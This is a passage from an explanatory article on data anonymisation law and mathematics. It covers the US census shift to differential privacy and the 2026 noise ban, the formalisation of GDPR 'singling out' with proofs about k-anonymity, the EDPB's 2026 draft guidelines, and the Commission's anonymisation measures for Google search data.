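The 2010 census produced a very large number of such totals. The Bureau had protected them mainly by *swapping*, or exchanging some households' records between areas before counting. Researchers later used the published tables to reconstruct individual records. Nissim reports that for 71 per cent of the population, they recovered sex, race, ethnicity and census block exactly, and age to within a year. They then matched the reconstructed records with commercial databases from 2010 and correctly identified 52 million people, or 17 per cent of the population. The Bureau had earlier estimated the risk at 0.003 per cent.

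The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that random guessing would also produce many matches. The FERPA game includes this comparison with guessing, and without it the 71 per cent figure does not show how much an attacker gains from the tables. Bureau researchers replied in 2023 with a test on people whose race or ethnicity differed from that of most of their neighbours, for whom guessing the majority would always be wrong. They reported 95 per cent accuracy for 3.4 million such people, which is much stronger evidence that the tables leaked information.

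### Noise in the 2020 census

The Bureau switched to differential privacy for the 2020 census. It had used the method for data on commuting patterns since 2008.

The simplest way to make a count differentially private is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution. The typical size of the noise depends on ε, not on the count. With ε = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 2.8 people, which is negligible for a county of 100,000 but large for a block of ten. The Bureau's system was more complicated and left state population totals exact, but it had the same basic weakness in small areas.

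Many of the objections therefore came from people who draw electoral districts, which they assemble from small areas. Christopher Kenny and colleagues analysed trial data from the system in 2021 and found that it systematically undercounted racially mixed precincts. The Bureau then reduced the noise, setting a total ε of 19.61 for the redistricting tables. In the worst case across all the tables together, this allows one person's data to make some combination of outputs more than 300 million times as likely, though the privacy loss from any single table is much smaller. The formal guarantee for the whole release was still weak, and its practical value depended on how well real attacks worked.

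Alabama sued the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, in March 2021. The state argued that deliberately altered figures were not the population counts that federal law entitles states to receive. In June a three-judge court refused to block the method, largely because the final figures did not exist yet and any harm was speculative. Alabama dropped the case later that year, so the court never decided whether Title 13 requires, permits or conflicts with differential privacy.

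Supporters of the method answered that earlier censuses had also distorted small-area data, through swapping. The Bureau kept the details of swapping secret, so users could not correct for the errors. With differential privacy, the Bureau could publish the amount of noise. Dwork argues that no other known method preserves as much useful data for a given level of privacy.

### The 2026 ban

On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce banned "noise infusion" in anything the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes (*Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, 2026). The agencies should instead use *coarsening*, such as rounding or combining groups, which makes figures less precise but not false. They may withhold figures only as a last resort. The stated priority is accurate and objective information, and the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*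 (2026) refers to concerns that noise had made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

The ban is broader than the order's definition suggests. The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to entries in a dataset, but the Bureau also counts the use of synthetic data and swapping, which exchanges existing values. The order therefore also rules out swapping, the method the Bureau had used in its censuses since 1990.

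Like HIPAA's list, the order is easy to check, because an official can find out whether a program adds random numbers. But the order regulates the method and Title 13 regulates the result, so following the order does not guarantee compliance with the statute. Every total in the brewery example was already coarsened. The order says it should not be interpreted to conflict with any law. If coarsening cannot protect people in a small town, the Bureau can only withhold the data.

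Critics also object to how the department made the decision. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) notes that the order took effect immediately, without public comment, and overrides the agencies' technical expertise. Dwork considers the motive political and quotes the Center for Renewing America, which opposes differential privacy. The Center complained that the method makes it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status from census data. Dwork replies that the Census Act requires the Bureau to conceal that kind of personal information.

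The ban remained in force in late 2026, and the Bureau was still working out how to apply it. The 2020 census figures will not change. The American Community Survey, a large annual survey, will move to permitted methods gradually, with a deadline of 2029. Census officials told statisticians in August that they were not discontinuing any data products (Hart, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, 2026). But they conceded that the ban would make some data impossible to publish (Talking Points Memo, *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, 2026). Hardy told a Harvard audience in October that the White House budget office was separately reviewing a proposal to add a citizenship question in 2030 (*Counted*, 2026). The Bureau plans to release sample tables in mid-2027, which will give outside researchers a first chance to test how well coarsening protects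 the next census.

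## What has been proved about the GDPR's idea of singling out?

European law has no counterpart to HIPAA's list of identifiers. Recital 26 of the GDPR says to consider cost, time and the available technology when judging which means of identification are "reasonably likely" to be used. It gives one example, singling out, but does not define it. The phrase appears nowhere else in the regulation, nor in the 1995 directive it replaced. A hospital that wants to publish patient data free of the GDPR's restrictions must therefore look elsewhere for a definition.

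### The three criteria of 2014

For years the main official guidance was the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014), in which an EU advisory body assessed common techniques against three risks. *Singling out* means isolating the records that identify an individual in a dataset. *Linkability* is the ability to connect two records about the same person or group. *Inference* is the ability to deduce one attribute, with significant probability, from others. The opinion's verdicts included these:

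| Technique | Is singling out still a risk? | Is linkability? | Is inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing names with codes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding noise to records | Yes | May not | May not |
| k-anonymity | No | Yes | Yes |
| ℓ-diversity | No | Yes | May not |
| Differential privacy | May not | May not | May not |

The Article 29 Working Party reasoned that k-anonymity should prevent anyone from being singled out, because k people share the same published attributes. It thought differential privacy should also make singling out impossible if the organisation released only statistics and chose its rules well. It considered a process robust if it met all three criteria, and said a process that failed any of them would need a thorough evaluation of the risks.

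The opinion was never binding. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the advisory body in 2018, did not formally endorse it, although the French and Irish authorities used its criteria in their own guidance. In *What a Hybrid Legal-Technical Analysis Teaches Us About Privacy Regulation*, Altman, Cohen and colleagues (2021) considered this opinion and a 2007 opinion from the same advisory body the most persuasive authority on the term.

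They also noticed that the official definition is circular, since it uses the word "identify", which singling out is supposed to explain. The opinion's examples are clearer. In one, researchers had location records, without names, for 1.5 million people, and four places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. In each example, a description fits exactly one person in the data, which Altman and colleagues call *isolation*.

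### Why isolation cannot be the test

In *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, Cohen and Nissim (2020) represent a description as a *predicate*, a yes-or-no question about one person's record, such as "Is this person 49 years old?" or "Is this person's rent at most a third of their salary?" A question that depends on other records, such as "Is this the tallest person in the file?", does not count. A predicate isolates someone if the answer is "yes" for exactly one record in the original data. The test uses the original data because a published average or a trained model has no records to isolate.

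No mechanism can guarantee that every attacker has only a very small probability of isolating a record. Suppose a file contains 365 people chosen at random, and every birthday is equally likely. An attacker who has seen nothing can guess that exactly one of them was born on 12 March, and this guess will be right about 37% of the time.

For the guess to isolate the first person in the file, that person must have the birthday, which has probability 1/365, and the other 364 people must not, which has probability (364/365)^364. The same calculation applies to each of the 365 people. Since the guess can isolate only one of them, the probabilities add up:

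365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 0.37

In a file of n people, a description that fits one person in n isolates somebody with probability

n × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) = (1 − 1/n)^(n−1)

As n grows, (1 − 1/n)^n tends to 1/e, where e is about 2.718. Leaving out one factor of (1 − 1/n) does not change the limit, because that factor tends to 1. The chance therefore stays at about 37 per cent whether there are 365 people or 365 million.

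An attacker can replace birthdays with a hash function, which scrambles each record into a number, and ask whether that number falls in the lowest 1/n of the range. This works without any knowledge of the population, provided the records vary enough. An attacker who makes three independent guesses succeeds at least once about 75 per cent of the time.

If isolation were the legal test, an organisation that published nothing would fail it. Altman and colleagues conclude that this test would either make anonymisation under the GDPR impossible or allow a high chance of singling out, and they doubt regulators intended either.

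### Counting only rare descriptions

Cohen and Nissim's solution, as in the FERPA game, is to compare the attacker with someone who makes the best possible guess without seeing the release. The comparison has to allow for how rare the description is. They call the probability that a random member of the population fits a description its *weight*, w. A blind guess with weight w isolates somebody in a file of n people with probability n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1). For a file of 1,000 people:

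| Share of the population that fits the description | Chance that a blind guess isolates someone |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | just under 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | just under 0.01% |

If an attacker isolates someone one time in ten with the description "born on 12 March", the release has not helped, because luck alone could explain that success rate. The same rate with "born on 12 March, vegan, speaks Dutch and plays the piano professionally" is far too high to be luck.

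Without this adjustment, the definition would allow some obvious privacy violations. Altman and colleagues imagine a mechanism that rolls a die, publishes one real record on a 5 or 6, and otherwise publishes an invented one. It exposes somebody's whole record a third of the time, yet stays below a flat limit of 37 per cent. It fails when the limit takes into account how rare a description is, because a complete record fits almost nobody else.

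In the repaired definition, an attacker *predicate singles out* by using the release to produce a description that has negligible weight and isolates a record, succeeding with a probability well above the blind guesser's. A mechanism is secure if no attacker can do this. "Negligible" means that the weight shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as the file grows. Cohen and Nissim also cover very common descriptions, which rarely isolate anyone because too many people fit them, but they are unsure what an attacker would gain from those.

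This attacker has no outside information about individuals but is assumed to know the mechanism and the distribution from which the records are independently drawn, and to have unlimited computing power.

### One count is safe, but many are not

Suppose a headmaster publishes the exact number of pupils, out of 527, who qualify for an advanced physics class. There are 528 possible values, from 0 to 527. If an attacker can use the published number to single out a pupil, a second attacker who has not seen it can guess one of the 528 values at random and use the same method. The guess is right one time in 528, so the first attacker can succeed at most 528 times as often as the second.

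Very rare descriptions still almost never isolate a pupil. If a description fits one person in a trillion, a blind guess isolates a pupil with a probability of about 5 in 10 billion, and multiplying by 528 gives less than one in three million. The general proof replaces 528 with n + 1 and works the same way, because a negligible probability multiplied by n + 1 remains negligible. Exact counts contain no noise, so they are not differentially private. A mechanism can therefore be secure in this sense without differential privacy.

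The protection disappears when the headmaster publishes many counts. An attacker looks for a birthday that exactly one pupil has, say 23 October, and then asks how many pupils were born on 23 October *and* missed at least 15 days of school. The answer, 1 or 0, reveals whether that pupil missed that many days. If each further question divides the population roughly in half, 30 questions give a description that fits fewer than one person in a billion. Cohen and Nissim prove that the attack works once the number of counts grows faster than the logarithm of n.

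Refusing to publish small counts does not prevent singling out, because the attacker can subtract one large count from another, as in the sickle cell example. The attacker asks how many pupils either have an even ID number or were born on 23 October and missed 15 days, and then subtracts the number with even ID numbers. This works if the pupil's ID number is odd.

Security against predicate singling out therefore does not compose. It can fail with only two releases, though the example is artificial. One mechanism publishes a secret key derived from part of the data, and the other publishes the last person's record encrypted with that key. Either output is harmless alone, but anyone with both can decrypt the record. The construction with counts matters more, since counts underlie most statistics. Cohen and Nissim expect that any other reasonable definition of singling out would also allow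 a single count, and so would also fail to compose.

There is evidence of this kind of weakness in real products. Altman and colleagues mention a commercial tool that researchers found vulnerable to reconstruction attacks, even though the French data protection authority had certified it as delivering "GDPR-level anonymity".

### Why differential privacy prevents the attack

The proof for differential privacy depends on a connection with *generalisation*, which is the extent to which a pattern found in a sample also holds in the wider population. Suppose Alice is in the file. As in the FERPA proof, the mechanism first runs without her record, this time with a stranger's in its place. The attacker's description then fits Alice with probability at most w, and putting her record back can raise that to at most e^ε × w + δ. Adding this up over everyone in the file, the chance that the description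 fits anybody at all is at most

n × (e^ε × w + δ)

With 1,000 people, ε = 1, δ = 0 and a description that fits one person in a billion, the limit is less than 3 in a million. The limit applies to singling out because any rare description that fits exactly one person also fits at least one.

Cohen and Nissim prove the result for any fixed ε and negligible δ, assuming that records are independent. The differential privacy guarantee must also cover everything the file contains about a person. Some companies apply differential privacy only to single events, such as one purchase or one click, and Altman and colleagues warn that the theorem does not extend to this weaker version. Where the theorem applies, it also avoids the problem with multiple releases, because differential privacy composes even though security against singling out does not.

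### Why k-anonymity can allow it

Suppose a k-anonymous table lists the dates of each patient's 30 visits to the doctor and puts patients in groups of ten. One group's entry gives the first visit as 1 January 2017, the second as between 1 and 10 February 2017, and so on up to the thirtieth. Ten people in the file fit this description, but hardly anyone else in the population would. An attacker who has the table therefore only needs to separate one person from the other nine.

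The attacker can add a guess to the published description, such as that the second visit was on 1 February. If the visits are spread evenly over the ten days, the same calculation as for birthdays, applied to a file of ten people, gives a 39 per cent chance of isolating one of them. The longer description is at least as rare as the published one, so this counts as predicate singling out.

Cohen and Nissim's theorem generalises the example. If the records contain enough randomness and at least one published group is small, the attacker succeeds with probability about 0.37 × η, where η is the probability that the group's published description is rare enough to count. The result holds even if the data holder treats every column as a quasi-identifier, and it also applies to ℓ-diversity and the related method t-closeness.

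The size of η depends on the data. A table that shows only sex and ten-year age bands has an η close to zero because millions of people fit each description, so the theorem establishes nothing about it. But k-anonymity software is usually designed to preserve as much detail as possible, so a table with many columns tends to have a high η.

Some methods fail more badly than the theorem implies. Altman and colleagues describe a table of 50 passport numbers, sorted into groups of ten and published as ranges from the lowest number in each group to the highest. Although each range covers ten people, the ends of the five ranges are ten people's actual passport numbers. They admit that no expert would do this, so Cohen's later attacks on k-anonymity, including the one on edX students, are better evidence of what can go wrong in practice.

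### From the theorems to the law

The legal argument starts from the rule that data are anonymous only if nobody in them is identifiable. Singling out is a way of identifying someone, so anonymisation has to prevent it. Predicate singling out is an especially serious form of singling out, so a technique that allows it does not anonymise. Preventing it is necessary but not sufficient, so a proof can show that a technique fails the legal standard but not that it meets it. A technique could prevent predicate singling out and still permit linkage or inference, and it could fail on records that are not independent. Cohen and Nissim add that a property should not be enough for legal approval if it does not survive repeated releases. The Article 29 Working Party treated even differentially private results as personal data if the organisation keeps the original data, because it can still identify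 the people in them, however good the noise added to the results.

The conclusion about k-anonymity contradicts the "No" in the 2014 table. Altman and colleagues suspect that the advisory body looked for unique rows in the published data when it should have considered the original data. By that test, a program that published every record twice would count as preventing singling out, because no published row would be unique.

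The later paper sees no comparable conflict over differential privacy, because the opinion also expected well-designed statistics to prevent singling out. The earlier paper had presented the table's "may not" as a disagreement, but the wording is vague enough to allow both readings.

Altman and colleagues distinguish three responses to a conflict between a proof and official guidance. A regulator can insist that the guidance is right, in which case the mathematical model has to change. It can treat the guidance as a rule for typical cases and the proof as an exception. Or it can accept that the guidance was wrong. They favour the last response here, because the attacks cover a large class of k-anonymity methods and do not depend on careless use. The opinion was also advisory, and its authors acknowledged that research would move on. Cohen and Nissim reject using k-anonymity to define singling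 out, because defining privacy as whatever a favoured technique provides has failed before.

### How strong is the argument?

Some lawyers reject the second step. Miranda Mourby and colleagues argued in 2018 that singling out matters only when someone is reasonably likely to use it to identify a person. On that reading, isolating an anonymous row might have no legal consequence. Altman and colleagues reply that, under the GDPR's definitions of personal data and pseudonymisation, read together with the 2014 opinion, data are personal if they permit singling out. This is a plausible interpretation of the text, but it cannot be proved mathematically.

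The model also covers a mechanism's behaviour across all possible datasets, while a hospital usually needs to know about one release. Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024), in *Anonymization*, describe a wider debate between "formalists", who prefer definitions that hold in any context, and "pragmatists", who also count safeguards such as contracts and restricted access. A pragmatist could accept every theorem and still defend a particular k-anonymous table that only vetted researchers can open. Altman and colleagues' result refutes the general claim that k-anonymity is enough to prevent singling out. They accept that experts with suitable data may still prevent it with k-anonymity, but say this needs an argument from the facts of the case.

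Both main theorems assume that records are independent. This does little harm to the result on k-anonymity, because a technique that is supposed to anonymise all data must also work on independent records. It weakens the reassuring result on differential privacy, which has the same gap for related people as the FERPA proof. However, the differential privacy result gains strength from holding even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The attack on k-anonymity doesn't need such power, because an efficient program can carry it out without knowing the population's distribution.

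A harder problem is that "negligible" describes what happens as a file grows without limit, but a real file has a fixed size. The theorem holds for any constant ε, including 50. Since e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹, for 1,000 people and a one-in-a-billion description the formula gives a probability limit far above 1, which rules out nothing. Altman and colleagues acknowledge that ε = 50 gives little protection and take this as further evidence that their condition is not sufficient.

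They also propose wording for regulators that replaces the limit with numbers. A release would pass if, for every combination of characteristics, it caused no large relative increase in the chance of isolating someone, or both the combination and successful isolation were very infrequent. They suggest setting "large" somewhere between 5 and 20 per cent and "infrequent" between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and leave the choice to policymakers. The 1 per cent limit looks generous, because they warn elsewhere in the article that an attack with a 1 per cent success rate could still succeed many times if a computer repeats it.

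It is still unclear whether an abstract predicate distinguishes a person in the sense the law means. "The patient whose record hashes to a low number" picks out one individual, but in an odd way. Altman and colleagues answer that the GDPR covers people who are identifiable "indirectly", and that limiting attackers to simple lists of attributes would not reflect how modern data analysis works. Cohen and Nissim point out that official guidance accepts descriptions without names, such as a man in a black suit.

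Under another reading, the test would be whether singling out leads to someone being treated differently. The legal scholar Leslie Stevens found support for this reading in earlier official documents but concluded that the 2014 opinion had abandoned it. The newest European guidelines, EDPB (2026), again refer to treating a person differently. When data fail a criterion, the guidelines call for testing whether isolated records allow singling out.

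On that reading, the attack on k-anonymity looks weaker. The attacker has a 37 per cent chance of describing exactly one person and may not know whether the guess was right. Altman and colleagues considered requiring a success rate well above 37 per cent for every description. This attack would then no longer count, but the mechanism that rolls a die and publishes real records would also pass. That example is a good reason to reject the change, but it does not show that someone in a group of ten patients is harmed when a stranger's guess happens to fit only them. Their argument for harm is that a rare description can help an attacker target the person or link the record to other data, as the Netflix researchers did with film ratings.

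### A hybrid method

Altman and colleagues use the example to recommend what they call a hybrid legal-technical approach. They want lawyers and computer scientists to develop concepts that both professions can define and check, rather than to turn the law into mathematics.

In practice, this starts with test cases whose legal outcome is clear. A candidate definition that gets one wrong has to change. The birthday guess ruled out defining singling out as isolation alone, because nobody should blame a data release for an attack that works without it.

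The team also has to decide early whether the definition should be necessary or sufficient, because this determines how to resolve unclear points in the law. Cohen and Nissim wanted a necessary condition, so they made it difficult for the attacker to succeed, whereas the researchers who modelled FERPA wanted a sufficient one and made it easy.

The approach also keeps legal and technical terms separate, so the article distinguishes "predicate singling-out" from "GDPR singling-out". Where the mathematics requires a threshold, the team should state it openly as a policy choice.

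Altman and colleagues' most ambitious recommendation is that lawyers and technical experts design concepts such as singling out together from the beginning. They conjecture that this is necessary because technical review comes too late. Technical experts reviewed the GDPR extensively while it was being drafted, including assessments of techniques such as k-anonymity, but the ambiguity in singling out survived. This history supports their view of late review, but it cannot show that earlier collaboration would have caught the problem.

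## How close have regulators come to a mathematical test of anonymity?

On 7 July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation. They will replace the 2014 opinion once they are final, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The public consultation closed on 30 October. The draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), sets no numerical limit on risk, but one footnote makes almost the same comparison as differential privacy.

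### Anonymous to whom?

Under the Board's legal test, data are anonymous if they do not relate to a person, or if the person they relate to is neither identified nor identifiable.

Information can relate to people through its content, its purpose or its effect. A taxi firm that records its cabs' locations to plan routes can also see when drivers take breaks, so the records relate to the drivers. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. If several people on a street are wearing black suits and several are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, that combination identifies that person. The likelihood of identification need not be zero, but it must be "insignificant", a term for which the Board gives no figure.

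Whether data is anonymous can depend on who holds it. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had replaced the names on comments from Banco Popular shareholders with codes and passed the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reports that the court held such data might not be personal for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But the SRB still had to tell the shareholders that their comments could go to Deloitte, because it could identify them when it collected the comments.

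The Board adds two limits. A contractor that processes data on a client's behalf has to judge whether people are identifiable from the client's perspective, so a company can't make its customer records anonymous by outsourcing the work. And if a holder is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify people, the data become personal for both.

An organisation can assess its data in two ways. Under the *contextual approach*, it works out who might obtain the data and what they could realistically do. Depending on the case, these people may include dishonest employees, journalists, foreign intelligence agencies and hackers. The Board warns against relying on anyone's lack of motive. An organisation may assume that people will obey the law unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. A contractual promise does not count as a legal prohibition and can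 only supplement technical protection.

The *simplified approach* ignores these differences and tests whether anybody could re-identify people. It is easier to apply, but an organisation that uses it may treat anonymous data as personal. The Board allows organisations to use it to show that their data are anonymous, but a complainant cannot use it to prove that the data are not anonymous.

### The three criteria

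Both approaches apply the same revised version of the 2014 criteria. The wording for linkage below follows Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), and PPC Land describes the patient and board game examples.

| Criterion | Data pass if… | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | no combination of attributes is unique to one individual | Five patient records, each with a different mix of sex, birth date, postcode and diagnosis |
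| No Linkage | no record matches, with certainty or high likelihood, the same person's record in another dataset | A shop's board game sales, which match a public website where players list the games they own |
| No Inference | nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about an individual | Six engineers earn €550,000 in total and five of them earn €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000 |

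Passing all three criteria is meant to be sufficient for anonymity but not necessary. Data that fail one need further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous. For example, suppose a cinema asks its customers 30 free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, so the survey fails No Record Isolation, but the data can still count as anonymous if nothing in the answers points to a known person. Cohen and Nissim's condition, by contrast, is necessary but not sufficient.

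The Board says that an organisation can generally test No Record Isolation on the published data alone. A k-anonymous table would therefore pass, which is a mistake that Altman and colleagues also suspected in the 2014 opinion. However, the new draft rules out their example of a program that publishes every record twice, because the Board defines a "record" as everything known to relate to one individual. Anyone who knows how the program works would treat the two copies as one record, which is then unique.

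The attack on k-anonymity from their earlier work might not violate any of the other criteria. In one of the Board's examples, someone infers salaries from a staff dataset, gets one right, and can only guess which one. The Board considers this technique too ineffective to violate No Inference. The k-anonymity attacker is in a similar position, with a 39 per cent chance of isolating one patient in a group of ten and perhaps no way to check the result. So a table could allow predicate singling out and still pass the Board's criteria. That is a fault if singling out matters even when nobody can act on it, which is the point of disagreement described earlier.

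### The comparison behind differential privacy

Cohen, Altman and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* that the 2014 opinion's definition of inference is far too broad. Under it, a study linking smoking to cancer permits an inference about every smoker, including those who never took part.

The new draft excludes such cases. An inference counts only if it concerns an identifiable individual, could affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data in question, and could not come from general knowledge or from data about the population at large. In one of the Board's examples, a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and applies this to a new customer. The resulting inference about the customer does not make the old records personal data.

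Paragraph 71 explains how to tell the two kinds of inference apart. Ideally, the organisation traces how someone made the inference. If it can't, it can recreate the release without the person's records and check whether the same inference can still be made. If the original data no longer exist, it can try to show that the inference could have come from general knowledge.

The Board's footnote states the second method mathematically. D is the original dataset and A is the anonymisation process, so A(D) is the release. D′ is a copy of D without any data about John Smith, and S is some property of his, such as having a disease. If an inference about S works the same way from A(D) and A(D′), it cannot depend on John Smith's data, because D′ contains none.

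Differential privacy also compares a process run with a person's data to the same process run without it. But its definition covers every possible dataset, every person and every set of outputs, while the Board's test concerns one dataset, one person and one inference. If the process adds random noise, two runs will differ even on identical data, so the organisation would have to compare probabilities, as differential privacy does, rather than a single run of each version.

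A mathematical test would also need a tolerance. If a hospital reports 40 patients with a disease, removing John Smith's record may change the figure to 39. Hardly any useful statistic would pass if "in the same way" meant "exactly the same". Another footnote refers to whether the release leaves an observer with a "significantly different" belief about the person, but does not define how large a difference is significant.

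The parameter ε answers that question with a number. Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's record and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that John Smith has the disease. If δ is 0 and the definition is the version that exchanges one record for another, the odds can grow by a factor of at most e^ε:

| ε | Highest probability the attacker could reach |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 69% |

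Most people would probably call the last change significant and the first insignificant, but the Board's text does not settle whether the middle one is significant. An organisation that used differential privacy with a small ε would have a strong argument that it meets No Inference, but the guidelines do not make any value of ε a safe harbour. In Kaplow's terms, the Board's test is a standard, though it has a mathematical structure.

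### A proof for every attacker, or an assessment of the likely ones

Differential privacy protects people whoever receives the release, whereas the contextual assessment depends on who is likely to get the data.

The Board gives the example of a research institute with a table of diagnoses that also lists sex, year of birth and part of the postcode. A relative who knows a certain patient is in the table might be able to work out that patient's diagnosis. The institute restricts access and then considers who might obtain the table anyway, including its own staff, hackers, public authorities and people who receive it by accident. It concludes that none of them would know who had taken part, and that relatives are extremely unlikely to see the table.

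This conclusion may be sensible, and it spares the institute from adding noise that would damage its research. But it may no longer hold if the list of participants leaks a year later, even though the table has not changed. The Board therefore recommends safety margins and periodic reassessment. It also expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and faster. A differentially private release would not need reassessment after such a leak, because its guarantee already holds against an attacker who knows who took part.

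### Six principles for a regulation

Cohen and colleagues propose testing a regulation as a whole by modelling it as the set of mechanisms whose output an organisation may publish. The set must exclude the mechanism that publishes its input unchanged. It must include the mechanism that ignores its input and always prints "0", as well as at least one mechanism that produces something informative.

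If a mechanism counts as anonymous, anything computed from its output alone must count too, because further processing adds no information about the people in the data. k-anonymity fails this requirement. A program that publishes every record twice is k-anonymous with k = 2, but deleting the copies restores the original file, which need not be 2-anonymous.

Cohen and colleagues derive these requirements from six principles, which they applied to the 2014 opinion. The right-hand column below extends the exercise to the 2026 draft. Neither Cohen and colleagues nor the Board produced that reading.

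| Principle | What it requires | The 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Process protection | Judge how the output depends on the input | Partly met: No Inference does this, but No Record Isolation looks mainly at the output |
| Format neutrality | Apply to tables, query systems and trained models alike | Mostly met: the draft covers statistics, synthetic data and AI models, though two criteria mainly suit individual records |
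| Inclusion-based protection | Count only what a release reveals because a person's data were included | Met by the comparison of A(D) with A(D′) |
| Composition awareness | Control the total leakage from several releases | Weakly met: the Board warns about combined releases but offers no way to add up the risk |
| Transparency | Remain safe if the method becomes public | Mostly met: the Board assumes that attackers may use information about the anonymisation process |
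| Protective assumptions | Assume as little as possible about recipients | Met by the simplified approach, less so by the contextual one |

The largest gap concerns composition, the way risk accumulates across releases. An organisation that has published ten tables has to consider whether an eleventh would reveal something when combined with them, but the Board gives it no way to measure how much risk the first ten have already created.

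Cohen and colleagues' comparison of eight concepts gives an unqualified "yes" on every property to differential privacy and to one of the two versions of linkability. The result for differential privacy is less independent than it may seem, because Nissim, a co-author of the paper, helped invent differential privacy, and the inclusion principle is close to the idea behind it. A regulator who cares mainly about whether anyone will actually be identified could reject that principle or the one on protective assumptions. The requirements on composition and further processing are harder to reject, because an attacker can combine releases or process them regardless of the regulator's views.

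### When is an AI model anonymous?

The Board had already applied the legal test to AI in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish data protection authority. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, both the likelihood of extracting data about people in the training set and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, must be insignificant. The opinion does not set a threshold either. National authorities decide case by case, considering factors such as how the developer selected the data and tested the model against known attacks.

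The 2026 draft applies the No Inference criterion to models. A model fails if a user can give it some facts about a person and get it to produce new information about them that is specific and meaningful in the Board's sense.

The comparison in paragraph 71 is harder to make for a model than for a table. Producing A(D′) means training another model without one person's data, and a large model may have been trained on data about millions of people. (Erasing one person from a trained model raises the same difficulty.) Cohen and colleagues recommend judging the training procedure instead of the finished model. If the procedure is differentially private, one proof covers everyone in the training data without any retraining. Someone would still have to decide which ε makes the risk insignificant.

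### Google's search data

The European Commission has gone further than the Board in setting numbers, though only for one company. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines. Google's original method released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed the exact same text in the previous 13 months. According to PPC Land, this removed at least 90 per cent of distinct queries, and only one company took out a licence.

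On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to use a different method. Google must remove account names, IP addresses and exact times, and then apply these limits:

| What Google checks | Limit |
|---|---|
| Rare terms | Google deletes a query unless more than 50 signed-in users have searched for each name, number and word in it over 13 months |
| Length | It deletes roughly the longest 5 per cent of distinct queries in each language |
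| Region, device type and language | At least 1,000 signed-in users must share the combination within a day. Otherwise Google gives only the country, and deletes the record if that group is still too small |
| Linked searches | It may link at most three successive queries by the same user |

The rare-terms limit removes only 10 to 20 per cent of distinct queries. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page, 95 per cent of users will be in groups of at least 29,000. Recipients must also keep the data in a separate environment, pass regular audits and sign contracts that forbid re-identification.

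An auditor can check these limits, but they don't define anonymity. Members of each group of 1,000 share only a region, device type and language, not searches or clicks. PPC Land reports that 80 to 90 per cent of distinct queries over 13 months come from a single user, so many of the shared records will be unique. Under the Board's draft criteria, the dataset would probably fail No Record Isolation, and whether it is anonymous would depend on further analysis, as with the cinema survey. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable*, a legal commentary, defends the Commission's measures.

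Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer who advised the Commission, wrote that the team did not seek a formal guarantee like differential privacy because it would be "largely incompatible with achieving reasonable utility for this use case", according to PPC Land. Smaller search engines most need the rare queries, but differential privacy has to hide anything that depends on one person.

The team instead defined when the risk that remains after the technical measures is too high. This is the case if an attacker could do any of the following:

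- choose a particular person and, with significant probability, find some of their searches with high certainty
- choose a random record and, with significant probability, identify the user with high certainty
- identify a large number of users with high certainty by fairly simple methods.

This resembles a formal definition because it includes an attacker, a goal and a probability of success. But as reported, the tests do not put numbers on "significant probability" or "high certainty".

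According to The Next Web's *Google’s top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU*, Google said its researchers had re-identified individual users in under two hours from data processed under the April draft of the measures. The Commission replied that Google had used 10 to 15 engineers over at least two months, ignored the contractual safeguards and selected worst cases. It also said that none of Google's examples met any of the three tests.

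The Commission's experts tried to work out which queries came from the same user. For queries on similar topics, their success rate in groups of 1,000 queries was as low as 10 per cent. Their report gave a success rate of 20 per cent for very similar queries in groups of 5,000, but Google found that this was an error, and the correct figure was about 50 per cent. The Commission considered this a clerical error that did not affect the findings.

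Both sides may be right about their own experiments, because they tested different things. Google's results suggest that some people were identifiable under the draft, and the Commission's suggest that a randomly chosen user was hard to trace. Google's figure does not describe the final version, because the Commission later tightened the measures, raising the minimum group from 50 to 1,000 users and enlarging the regions. The Board says in its general guidelines that a technique for identifying people can succeed even if it identifies only one person in a large dataset, and that a dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. By that standard, the Commission's tests give too little weight to a few worst cases.

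The Board had commented on the draft measures before it adopted its own guidelines. In a letter of 5 May, its chair wrote that contracts could help reduce a remaining risk in this case because a binding Commission decision would impose them, but that altering the data had to play the prominent role (Talus, 2026). The Board added that its comments were not a general endorsement and that the same measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other cases.

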